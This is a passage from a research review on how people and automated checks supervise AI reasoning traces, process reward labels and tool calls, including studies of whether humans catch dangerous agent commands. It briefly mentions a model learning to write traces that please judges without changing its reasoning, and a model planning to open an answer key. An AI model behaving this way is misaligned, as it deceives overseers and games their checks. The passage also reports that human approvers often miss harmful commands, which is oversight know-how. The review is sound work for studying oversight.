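Human labels were by far the best of the four sources for finding errors, despite providing the least data. They covered only MATH problems, but their advantage held on the two harder sets. For picking one of eight answers, the four sources were within two points of each other, and all did slightly worse than choosing the most common answer, which was right 66.2 per cent of the time. The answer-picking test also penalises a reward model for rejecting a right answer reached through bad reasoning.

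Zhang and colleagues blame the poor error-finding on noise in the rerun labels, which depend heavily on the model doing the reruns. Noise is part of the explanation, but they also point out that reruns predict future success, whereas a process reward model is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct. ProcessBench scores against human verdicts on correctness, so a perfect measure of step advantage would lose points. In the example above, the wrong guess that raises the chance of success to 0.70 counts as an error. The comparison is good evidence that people recognise incorrect steps better than reruns do, but it doesn't show that they are better at recognising steps worth computing.

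### Who supplies the labels now

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources, keeping a solution only when the reruns and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. In a trial on the 860,000 samples, about 40 per cent passed this filter. A reward model of the same size as those in the table, trained on the filtered labels, scored 73.5 for finding errors and picked right answers 67.6 per cent of the time. This shows that a developer can do better on both tests without human labels, but not that the filtered labels were individually better than human ones, because the model had more data to start from than PRM800K offers. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, did better still at finding errors, scoring 87.9 when simply asked to find the first one.

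Most methods published since then aim to reduce the need for human labels further. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) describes methods that choose which steps are worth compute-intensive reruns, and others that learn from noisy labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes training without step labels or known answers. People still help test the results. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), human labels provide an accurate signal, a benchmark for other methods and starting data for automatic ones.

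Some of the evidence for step labels doesn't support human labels in particular. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step labels remain particularly important for finding errors, and bases this partly on the best reward model in its comparison, which had large amounts of them. But that model, by Zhang and colleagues, got its labels from reruns and a language model. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) supports human labels more directly, noting that automatic step labels can still be worse than judgments by people or language models, although filtering helps.

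Newer work also treats useful wrong steps as a source of labeling error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects rerun labels that overrate a wrong step because of reflection, in which the model continues from that step, fixes the mistake and still reaches the answer. This correction makes sense for a reward model that checks correctness, but for one meant to guide computation, it could remove the evidence that the wrong step was useful.

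A few labels go beyond correctness. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes PRMBench, a test that classifies flawed steps under simplicity, soundness or sensitivity. A language model introduces the flaws and people verify them. Simplicity is closer than correctness to efficient reasoning, but a person who confirms that a step is redundant hasn't estimated how much the useful steps helped.

### When nobody can check the answer

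Reruns need a correct final answer to compare with, and a mathematical proof doesn't have one. Developers have found substitutes for human labellers here too. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and looks for problems in them, with a second check on whether the reported problems are real. Its developers improved the verifier on increasingly difficult proofs by using more computation for automatic labelling instead of human annotation. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

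*LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The method translates each step into Lean and labels it correct if the checker accepts it. The checker is reliable, but the translation can be wrong. An audit of one class of rejected steps found that 26 of 30 were mathematically sound, so the researchers left such cases out of the training data. They also mark the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. So which step should be marked can depend on the convention, even when everyone agrees about the mathematics.

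Outside mathematics, it is often unclear what counts as a correct step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that for agents, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, so developers estimate it from eventual outcomes. In robotics, people can label progress directly by judging how far along a task is. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) reports that these labels relate more closely to the meaning of the task than automatic labels do, but automatic labels are easier to produce in quantity. In some systems, people therefore label only uncertain or informative states.

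Human step labels could therefore add the most where there is neither an answer key nor a proof checker. But ProcessBench's experts needed reference solutions to label hard problems quickly and well, and PRM800K's labellers had the final answers. Labellers would have neither for a problem that nobody has solved. They could still catch a false statement or a gap in an argument, but, as Byrnes warned, they might not know enough to tell whether a line of reasoning was worth pursuing.

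## Picking out the reasoning steps that mattered

A reasoning step can be correct and still not have been worth computing. To judge whether it was, an overseer has to know which steps helped the model reach its answer. A reasoning trace seems to show this, because it is in ordinary language and reads like someone working through a problem. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that have models reason in steps also present those steps as a way to interpret the model.

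A step can look essential even when the model would have reached the same answer without it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) notes that readers can't tell from a transcript whether the model needed its trace. To find out, someone has to alter the trace and see what the model does. Several research groups have done this, and some have compared the results with what readers believe.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

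Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 university graduates a 50-question test. Each question showed a grade-school math problem from GSM8K and the start of a reasoning trace, up to a target sentence. Four of the earlier sentences were labeled A to D. Participants had to pick the labeled sentence whose removal would change the target sentence, and they saw the beginning of the changed version as a hint. The traces came from two openly available reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

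To determine the right answers, the researchers removed one sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target sentence again. They switched off the randomness with which models normally choose words, so that only the deletion could cause a difference. Another language model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were, on a scale up to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and found no mistakes. Each question combined one sentence whose removal changed the target with three whose removal did not.

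Participants answered an average of 29.0 per cent of questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent. People with science degrees did no better than others, and neither did people who knew about reasoning traces or used AI often. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, since participants typically spent 44 seconds on a question and could earn a bonus for a high score.

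Participants scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and only 20.9 per cent on Qwen3's. The second figure is below chance, which suggests that they preferred sentences that looked relevant but had no effect. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and 10 of those 25 answers (40 per cent) were right. The paper's abstract gives 42 per cent, which is impossible with 25 questions, since 11 right answers would make 44 per cent. Guessing would get 10 or more of the 25 right about 7 per cent of the time, so even the popular answers may have been little better than chance.

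One question concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The labelled sentences are a remark that James is doing sprints (A), a restatement of the problem with all its numbers (B), "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" (C), and a proposal to understand the components first (D). The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice is C, because without it the model stops listing facts and begins to work out what it should find first. B is the only option that contains the number 60, but deleting it makes no difference because the model can still read that number in the problem.

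Another question is closer to a decision about computation, because it concerns whether the model checks its answer or finishes. A shopper buys 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, with every second glass at 60 per cent of the price. The trace has already reached the right total of 64 dollars when the target sentence appears, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this sentence depended on the one that works out the discounted price, but it depended on the filler phrase that opens the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without that phrase, the model goes straight on to state the total, and no reader could have predicted this from what the phrase means.

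### What the deletion test leaves out

These results are weaker evidence against human oversight than the scores suggest. The problems were so easy that both models solved all of them, so most sentences in the traces probably made little difference to the answer. Levy and colleagues also tested only which deletions changed the next sentence, and that sentence can change without affecting the answer. James runs 540 metres a week whether the model starts by listing the facts or making a plan. An overseer would mainly want to know whether a deletion changed the answer, which the study did not measure.

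Deletion also misses the effect of anything that appears twice. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one leaves the other, so neither counts as having an effect. A participant who chose B in the sprint question was right that the model needed the number 60, and wrong only about the effect of deleting one copy of it. Switching off randomness also distorts the results. When two sentences are almost equally likely, a deletion that shifts the odds just enough to change which one the model writes counts as much as a deletion that makes the original sentence very unlikely.

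The study is better evidence that people can't predict from a model's trace what it will do next. Some steps help only if the model follows them up, like the first reveal in the example with two hidden parts. A reader who can't tell what makes a model continue will struggle to rate those steps.

### Measuring the effect on the answer

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured step advantage by rerunning the model 50 times from each point in a solution and counting how often it reached its original final answer, right or wrong. They tested small Qwen3 models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on 180 problems, ranging from GSM8K to AIME, a competition for strong American school students.

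In one geometry solution, the model checks its work twice. The first check, for an error in the problem setup, has no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. The second, about 85 steps later, is for an error in the coordinates of point A. It uncovers a sign error and raises the chance from about 52 per cent to about 94. With 50 reruns for each percentage, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so random variation can't plausibly explain the increase.

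Du and colleagues say the two checks look equally important from the text alone. This slightly overstates the point, because the second check identifies a specific possible error, and a reader who worked through the geometry could confirm that the sign was wrong. But the reader still wouldn't know whether the model was about to find the error anyway, and the step advantage depends on that.

They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Fifty reruns are too few to establish this for a single step, so they looked for shifts that lasted over many neighbouring steps. In the main test set, only 1.8 per cent of steps qualified. A judge who dismissed every step would therefore be right about 98 per cent of the time without finding any of the consequential ones.

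For this reason, the researchers scored judges on how well they ranked the steps. Their measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, is high when the consequential steps come near the top of the list. A random order scores about 0.02 and a perfect one scores 1. Because the labels come from a limited number of reruns, even a judge who knew every step's true advantage would score less than 1. Du and colleagues estimated this noise ceiling at roughly 0.6 by using half the reruns to predict labels made from the other half.

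All the judges were language models, not people. Some were ordinary models that received instructions to rate each step's advantage between −1 and 1. The best of them reached about a ninth of the noise ceiling on the main test set and about a sixth on a competition that it had not seen. Others, called critics, had first trained on thousands of measured steps, and they did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer:

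| The solution ends in | Random order | Trained critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | about 0.02 | 0.18–0.32 | about 0.6 |
| A right answer | about 0.02 | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The critics' success with wrong answers may be partly superficial, because these models often produced a wrong answer abruptly at the end of a solution, and a critic can learn to flag the line that states the answer. In solutions that reached the right answer, the critics did poorly even on the steps they ranked highest. Of the top 0.5 per cent in the main test set, only 8 to 16 per cent were consequential, against a ceiling of 72 per cent. Larger critics did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text may not contain the information they needed.

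It is unclear how well people would do on this task. They might understand the mathematics better than a small model does, but they would have to read dozens or hundreds of steps to find the one or two that mattered, and ordinary labellers get no feedback from reruns. Researchers could test this with the rerun data that Du and colleagues have published, by showing people pairs of steps from the same solution and asking which one helped more.

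### Plans, second thoughts and calculations

The kind of step that matters most depends on how one measures importance. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues sorted the sentences of 20 traces into types, such as planning, calculating or expressing doubt. The traces came from one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model working on ten problems, each of which it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

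The researchers first interrupted the model before and after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately, 100 times at each point. Calculations changed these answers most. The researchers then let the model continue reasoning from the same points, and compared runs that kept the original sentence with runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. In this test, plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to go back and reconsider, affected the final answer more than calculations did.

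The two results are consistent because a model that has chosen a plan will usually do the calculation anyway, as in the earlier example of a problem that depended on one multiplication. Forcing the model to answer therefore comes closer to measuring the value of computation, while letting it continue shows which steps changed the course of its reasoning.

One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The trace first multiplies the five base-16 digits by four binary digits each, which gives 20. The multiplication is right, but 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three places and the answer is 19. To get there, the model has to revise its method even though its arithmetic contains no mistake. A sentence that proposes another way to count could matter a great deal here, although it computes nothing.

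An instruction to "mark the important steps" would therefore be ambiguous. One labeller might mark the calculations and another the change of plan, and both could be right. The evidence for the pattern is still thin, since the main analysis covered only 20 traces from one model. Du and colleagues found something similar in part of their data. In correct solutions by a small model with its long reasoning mode off, the steps that most often mattered were expressions of doubt and self-checks. With the mode on, they were expressions of doubt and calculations.

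### Reading importance from inside the model

A language model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer of the network produces as it processes text, might show which steps matter even if the text doesn't. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from the activations at one step whether the model could do without that step.

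They used five reasoning models and kept only problems that a model got wrong at least four times in five without its reasoning trace. They removed as many steps from each trace as they could while the model still reached the right answer, and counted the remaining steps as important. Half the steps in the test set were important and half were removable, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The probes were right at least 80 per cent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model that read only the text, was right at most 60 per cent of the time. The probes also had to judge each step before the model had written any later ones.

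The labels came from a procedure that used the models' internal workings, which may have favoured the probes, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels as a control. Such a bias would not explain another of their results. Removing steps in the order Gemini recommended left a larger set of supposedly essential steps than removing them in random order. This happened for all five models on both sets of problems. For example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B kept 31.7 per cent of its steps under Gemini's ranking on one problem set, and 26.2 per cent under a random one. The two procedures also differed in how they chose which steps to consider, so the ranking may not account for the whole gap, but a strong reader with the full text should still have done better than a random order.

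Probes trained on one model's activations also predicted which steps were important for another model. A developer could use them to point overseers to the steps worth reading. But the overseers would then be relying on the probe to identify the important steps, and would check only whether those steps are correct and acceptable.

### Catching wrong answers with a trace

An overseer may use a trace just to decide whether to believe the answer. Visible thinking can make a chatbot seem more trustworthy without improving its advice, so the useful test is whether people who see the trace accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

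Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran this test with 125 high-school graduates. Each of them judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1 to problems in the style of an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most could not solve themselves. Four of the answers were right and four wrong, and each correct judgment earned 25 cents. Different groups saw different material with the answer:

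| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These results don't support the abstract's claim that traces make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are right. The claim better fits the effect of showing people an argument in favour of the answer, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

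Each group had only 25 people and gave about 100 judgments of each kind. The 15-point gain in accepting right answers is roughly two standard errors, and the 7-point drop in accepting wrong answers after arguments on both sides is about one. The traces therefore probably helped a little. The apparent advantage of two-sided arguments would need a larger study to confirm. With the trace, participants still judged only 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 53.8 per cent without it.

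Participants judged the AI's answers less accurately when they felt its traces had helped them. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the AI got its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time and judged 55.8 per cent of cases correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they were more suspicious and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. Training a model on ratings of how helpful its traces are would therefore reward the traces that made these readers least careful.

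People did far better in an experiment with short traces. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions in six formats, most of them about four steps long, and planted one error in some. In the plain step-by-step format, participants located the error in 95.5 per cent of the flawed traces and wrongly reported one in 7.7 per cent of the sound ones. Each percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgments, but the result fits the evidence from step labels that people can recognise a false step when they can follow the problem.

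Lim and colleagues also asked the same participants which step led most directly to the final answer. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). These traces had only about four steps, and the question was more specific than "which steps are important?", so people are unlikely to agree more on long traces.

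Participants also misjudged which format helped them. More of them preferred a format that states a plan before carrying it out (26 per cent) than the plain one (22 per cent). With the plan, they located only 57.1 per cent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 19.2 per cent of the sound traces. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar gap between preference and accuracy. Eighty people checked answers to GSM8K problems using either a plain trace or one divided into self-contained steps with links between them. They rated the structured trace as more useful and easier to use, but judged 62 per cent of answers correctly with it and 68 per cent with the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance. The structured traces were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the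 layout.

In the four user studies of *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers found DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning traces more demanding and frustrating than summaries, explanations written afterwards, or correct traces generated by a program.

### When the model can't do without its trace

Some researchers think results like Levy and colleagues' make traces look less informative than they are. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may produce a trace that has little to do with its answer. When a problem is too hard to solve that way, the model has to use what it writes, so a reader should learn more from the trace.

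In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested this by planting an error in one step, cutting the trace off there, and making the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the final answer was wrong in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K, 22.3 per cent on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9 per cent on hard reasoning puzzles. The planted errors were numerical in GSM8K and verbal in the other two sets, so Jia and Mu also planted numerical errors in a harder arithmetic task, where 64.5 per cent led to a wrong answer. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and fewer errors led to wrong answers in one trained specifically for reasoning. Even so, GSM8K was the set where the answer depended least on the written steps, and Levy and colleagues took all their problems from it.

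Du and colleagues' reruns are consistent with this. Almost all solutions to AIME problems contained at least one consequential step, but fewer solutions to easier problems did. In a separate test on moral dilemmas, 58 per cent of traces had a consequential step when the model had to decide for itself, compared with 15 per cent when the prompt suggested an answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing a single step changed the answer of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini between 74 and 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks, but changed the answers of general-purpose models less than 18 per cent of the time. OpenAI doesn't show users its models' original reasoning traces, so the steps tested were presumably ones that o4-mini wrote in its reply.

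Researchers also disagree about what counts as a misleading trace. In one common test, they add a hint to the prompt and call the trace unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such a trace may just be incomplete, since no short text can describe everything a large network computes. Many traces that failed this test passed other tests, and for some models more than half did.

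These are good reasons to keep reading traces on hard problems, especially to look for unacceptable steps. If a model has to write down a plan to open the answer key before it can carry the plan out, a reader has a chance to catch it. Ranking the steps by how much they helped is a different task, and it still seems difficult on harder problems. Nikankin and colleagues used only problems that the model needed its trace to solve, but Gemini did little better than chance at identifying the important steps.

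Training a model on judgments of its reasoning traces can also make the traces less informative, because the model may learn to write what its judges like without changing how it reaches its answers.

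## Supervising when an AI searches the web or calls a tool

When a model calls a tool, it writes a request, such as a web query or a sum for a calculator, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result. A log can list every call and its result, so an overseer doesn't have to search pages of reasoning for the decision to call a tool. If people judge a model's use of computation badly mainly because they can't see it, they should judge tool calls much better.

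### WebGPT: people rated the answers

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave a text-only browser to GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and trained GPT-3 on human judgments of web research. The model could search, follow a link, scroll, look for a phrase, save a quotation, or stop and write its answer.

The researchers collected 6,209 demonstrations, in which people answered questions using the same browser, and 21,548 comparisons, in which people chose between two finished answers with their quotations. The model first learned to imitate the demonstrations. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. When the reward model picked one of 64 answers from the largest imitating model, people preferred it to a single answer from an imitating model 68 per cent of the time. The figure for reinforcement learning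 against the same reward model was 58 per cent. People also preferred the answers picked from 64 to the demonstrators' own answers 56 per cent of the time.

In the comparisons, labellers rated the model's answers, not its browsing decisions. Two equally good answers deserved the same rating even if the model had opened three pages for one and forty for the other. Labellers also marked which sources were trustworthy and which claims were supported, but training used only their overall verdicts. Even when judging finished answers, they agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time.

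People did influence how the model used computation, because it was trained to copy every command they issued in the demonstrations, including wasted clicks. The best results came from browsing 64 times per question. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this worked partly because the model could visit many more websites and then evaluate what it found with hindsight. Nobody asked the raters whether the better answer justified the extra browsing.

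### Rewarding only the answer

Each WebGPT comparison took a person about ten minutes. For questions with a short known answer, a program can do the scoring instead. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models this way. For a question such as "Which river flows through the city where Mozart was born?", one round of training goes like this:

1. The model reads the question, with instructions to reason, to search if it lacks some knowledge, and then to answer.
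2. It writes some reasoning and puts a query, such as "Mozart birthplace", between two markers.
3. The software detects the closing marker, runs the query, and pastes the results into the text.
4. The model reads the results and continues. It may search again, for "river in Salzburg", until it answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.
5. A program compares the answer with the stored one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
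6. In one version of the method, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and training compares each score with the group's average. If two attempts out of five are right, the average is 0.4. The right attempts are 0.6 above it and become more likely, while the others become less likely. Only the text that the model wrote counts in this update, not the pasted results.

Models trained this way did better than the same models using other ways of adding search results, by 41 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 20 per cent with 3 billion. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method, which also needs no examples of good reasoning steps.

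Suppose one of the two right attempts looked up Mozart's birthplace and the other remembered it. The reward doesn't account for computation, so both score 0.6 above the average, and training encourages the needless search as much as it would a useful one.

### Too many calls, and too few

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested models on grade-school maths problems with and without tools. They called a problem simple for a model if the model could solve it at least half the time without tools. Models with access to tools still made an average of 0.93 calls per simple problem, almost as many as on harder ones. Frontier models' accuracy on simple problems fell from 93.2 to 86.4 per cent when they had tools. Some of that drop may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers used the no-tool scores to choose the simple problems, which favours those scores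 in the comparison.

Open models trained with outcome-based rewards made 1.42 calls per simple problem, against 0.86 for ordinary open models. But outcome rewards don't always lead to more calls. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model learning to use image tools went from about 0.63 calls per example to between 0.10 and 0.12 during reinforcement learning.

Searching can also do harm when a model should admit that it doesn't know the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. With search, the models answered 68.8 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5 per cent without it, but they declined to answer only 47.7 per cent of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7 per cent. The first search helped OpenAI's o4-mini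 a lot and the gains levelled off at about seven searches, but the computation used per correct response kept rising.

The same models can search too little. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no tool call on problems they almost never solved without tools. Simply telling models to make fewer calls makes this worse. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, warned models that tools were expensive. For one small Qwen model, skipping a call on a hard task reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much as skipping one on an easy task.

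Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, distinguished between needing a tool's help and benefiting from it. They ran each question with and without the tool and measured the tool's benefit as the difference in score. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B described 500 people, places and other entities, search improved 44 per cent of the 350 answers that had been poor or middling without it, but worsened 32 per cent of the 150 good ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 both without searching and when it chose whether to search. Picking the better option for each question afterwards would have raised its score to 0.94. That 0.94 overstates what good judgment could achieve, because scores vary by chance, and the better of two such scores is higher on average even if searching makes no difference.

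These researchers also trained small networks to predict, from a model's activations, whether a call was worthwhile. The networks predicted fairly well whether the model needed help, but not whether the tool would provide it. Need depends only on the model and the question, but the benefit also depends on what the tool returns. A person who judges a search before it runs has the same difficulty. They may know that the model is unsure of a date but not whether the web page it is about to open gives the date correctly.

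### Penalising needless calls

A developer can reduce an AI's reward for each call it makes. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) reports that one method that does this, OTC-PO, cuts redundant calls without making answers less accurate. *AdaTIR* (2026) disputes this, reporting a 14.2 per cent loss of accuracy. But that comparison used a small model and allowed it at most one call per problem.

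More recent methods try to penalise only unnecessary calls. In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), the model also attempts each question without tools, and training discourages tool use mainly on questions where those attempts succeed. AdaTIR likewise adjusts its penalty to the difficulty of the question. Zeng and colleagues tried a reward that balances correctness against the number of calls, and separately trained models to prefer correct answers that took few calls over those that took many. Sun and colleagues left the model unchanged and used a probe of its activations to decide whether to start its reply with "I can solve this directly" or "I need to use a tool".

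| Method | Change in tool calls | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, balanced reward, 7B model | −66.7% | about the same |
| Zeng and colleagues, balanced reward, 32B model | −60.7% | about the same |
| Zeng and colleagues, preference for fewer calls, 32B model | −82.8% | +3% |
| *AdaTIR*, competition maths | −44.4% | +6.6 points |
| Sun and colleagues, probe | −38% | −1.7% |

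AdaTIR's gain in accuracy is about two more correct answers on a 30-problem exam. The reductions in tool calls are large enough to take seriously. To achieve them, the researchers measured whether the model could manage without the tool, so no person had to rate a call.

Others use a language model as the judge. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a small OpenAI model receives the question, the tool and the request, but not the result, and training penalises every call the model labels unnecessary. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) instead rewards tool calls made to get evidence needed for the answer. With this method, 78.8 per cent of calls were both necessary and used, against 69.0 per cent for a comparable model. Redundant calls fell from 13.5 per cent without the method's penalty to 1.0 per cent with it.

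Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, check every step of a search agent automatically. For each search, they put the query to the model as an ordinary question. If its answer from memory matches what the search found, they count the search as unnecessary. For each step without a search, another model checks the facts, and an error counts as a missing search. A right answer in the right format then earns:

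reward = 1 + λ × (share of steps with neither fault)

Here λ sets the size of the bonus. Unnecessary searches fell from over 27 per cent of searches in earlier systems to 2.3 per cent. Missing searches fell too, but even in the best result they made up 29.0 per cent of the steps without a search.

This check relies on hindsight, because it counts every search that confirms what the model remembered as a waste. Suppose λ is 0.25, the task takes one step, the model remembers the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and a search always finds it. Searching earns a reward of 1 when the model's memory was right and 1.25 when it was wrong, an average of 1.025. Answering from memory earns 1.25 if right and, ignoring a small reward for format, 0 if wrong, an average of 1.125. The model would learn to skip a search that raises its chance of being right from 90 to 100 per cent, which may be fine for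 trivia but not for the dose of a medicine.

### People labelling single steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of human labels on agents' steps among these studies. Computer science graduates labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs, in which agents searched the web, worked with files or served simulated customers. They gave a step +1 if it was correct and clearly advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. They also gave −1 to later steps that depended on a wrong step, until the agent corrected the mistake.

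Two annotators gave the same label 89.1 per cent of the time (kappa 0.767). They had help from official solutions and labels by three language models. When a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the models' labels, its labels matched the original ones on 84.06 per cent of steps. That is still high, so the original annotators weren't simply copying the models.

The +1 label comes closer to the value of computation than most labels for mathematics, because it covers steps that meaningfully reduce uncertainty. But the annotators worked from complete runs, so they could see what each search had found and what the agent did with it. The agreement is also weak evidence about the harder cases. Only about one step in twenty ended up with a 0, so two annotators could disagree about all of those and still agree on about 95 per cent of steps. Fan and colleagues found that language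 models struggled most with these neutral steps. They explain that a neutral step's usefulness often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses the evidence or when it turns out that another action would have been enough.

After reinforcement learning on 800 of the labelled runs, a model matched the human labels on 74.6 per cent of steps in the other 200, up from 55.3 per cent. The labels were therefore useful for training a judge, but this doesn't show that an agent trained on them would search better. In a separate test, language models chose among eight attempts at each research question. The best of these judges was 56.6 per cent accurate when it considered only the predicted outcome, and 64.2 per cent accurate when it also considered the quality of steps. The percentages fit a test of 53 questions, so the gain would be about four questions. It came from the models' own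 judgments of steps, not from training on human labels.

*Web-Shepherd* (2025) reports a similarly modest gain from giving an agent feedback while it works. A reward model scored the agent's steps on websites against a checklist, and its feedback raised the agent's success rate by 3.03 or 4.24 percentage points, depending on the reward model's size.

### Judging which run was more efficient

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, asked people about efficiency directly. Language models booked rides for simulated customers in Chinese, and annotators read two successful runs of the same task and chose the more efficient one. Han and colleagues fitted a score to 320 of these votes:

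score = success × 0.884^(extra tool calls) × 0.783^(extra messages to the customer)

Success is 1 or 0, and "extra" means more than people needed for the same task. On a log scale, an extra message counts about twice as much as an extra tool call.

On new tasks, the score predicted 90.6 per cent of votes when the runs differed in the number of messages. When they differed only in tool calls, people preferred the run with fewer calls 11 times and the one with more calls 11 times. A second annotator relabelled 23 such pairs and agreed with the first on 78.3 per cent of them, compared with 100 per cent of 17 pairs where the number of messages differed. The choices therefore weren't random, and people noticed something about the calls besides their number. Nobody measured the calls' value, so we don't know whether people noticed which calls were worth making.

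Han and colleagues mention an agent that checks travel times to several pickup points before booking. A similar case shows how a worthwhile check can look wasteful. Suppose a passenger has a train to catch. The usual pickup point is worth 10 if the road is open. There is a 10 per cent chance that the road is closed and the passenger misses the train, which is worth −40. A side street is always open but means a long walk with luggage, so it is worth 4. Without a check, the usual point has an expected value of 9 − 4 = 5, so the agent books it over the side street.

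A traffic search would use resources worth 0.4 and show whether the road is open. If it is, the agent books the usual point, and if not, the side street. The final choice then has an expected worth of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so:

VOC = 9.4 − 5 − 0.4 = 4

One time in ten, the search saves 44. The other nine times, it finds the road open and the agent makes the booking it would have made anyway, so a reviewer reading the log sees a call that achieved nothing.

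Comparing only successful runs makes the check look even worse, because the annotators never see runs that skipped it and ended with a missed train. The full score counts failures, but not heavily enough here. If the search counts as one extra call, an agent that always checks scores 0.884. An agent that never checks scores 1 in nine runs and 0 in the tenth, so it averages 0.90 and ranks higher even though one passenger in ten misses the train. Han and colleagues warn that counting calls can't distinguish useful verification from waste, and the annotators' even split supports this.

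### Approving calls before they run

People who use coding agents judge a huge number of tool calls before they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 per cent.

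A high approval rate is reasonable if nearly all the commands are harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people notice the harmful ones. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so real users may refuse more often. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

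Users also chose to see fewer permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a request, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

These approvals would make poor training data. A model that always predicted "yes" would match users on 97 per cent of requests, and if real users behave like the testers, most of the dangerous commands in the data would be labelled as approved.

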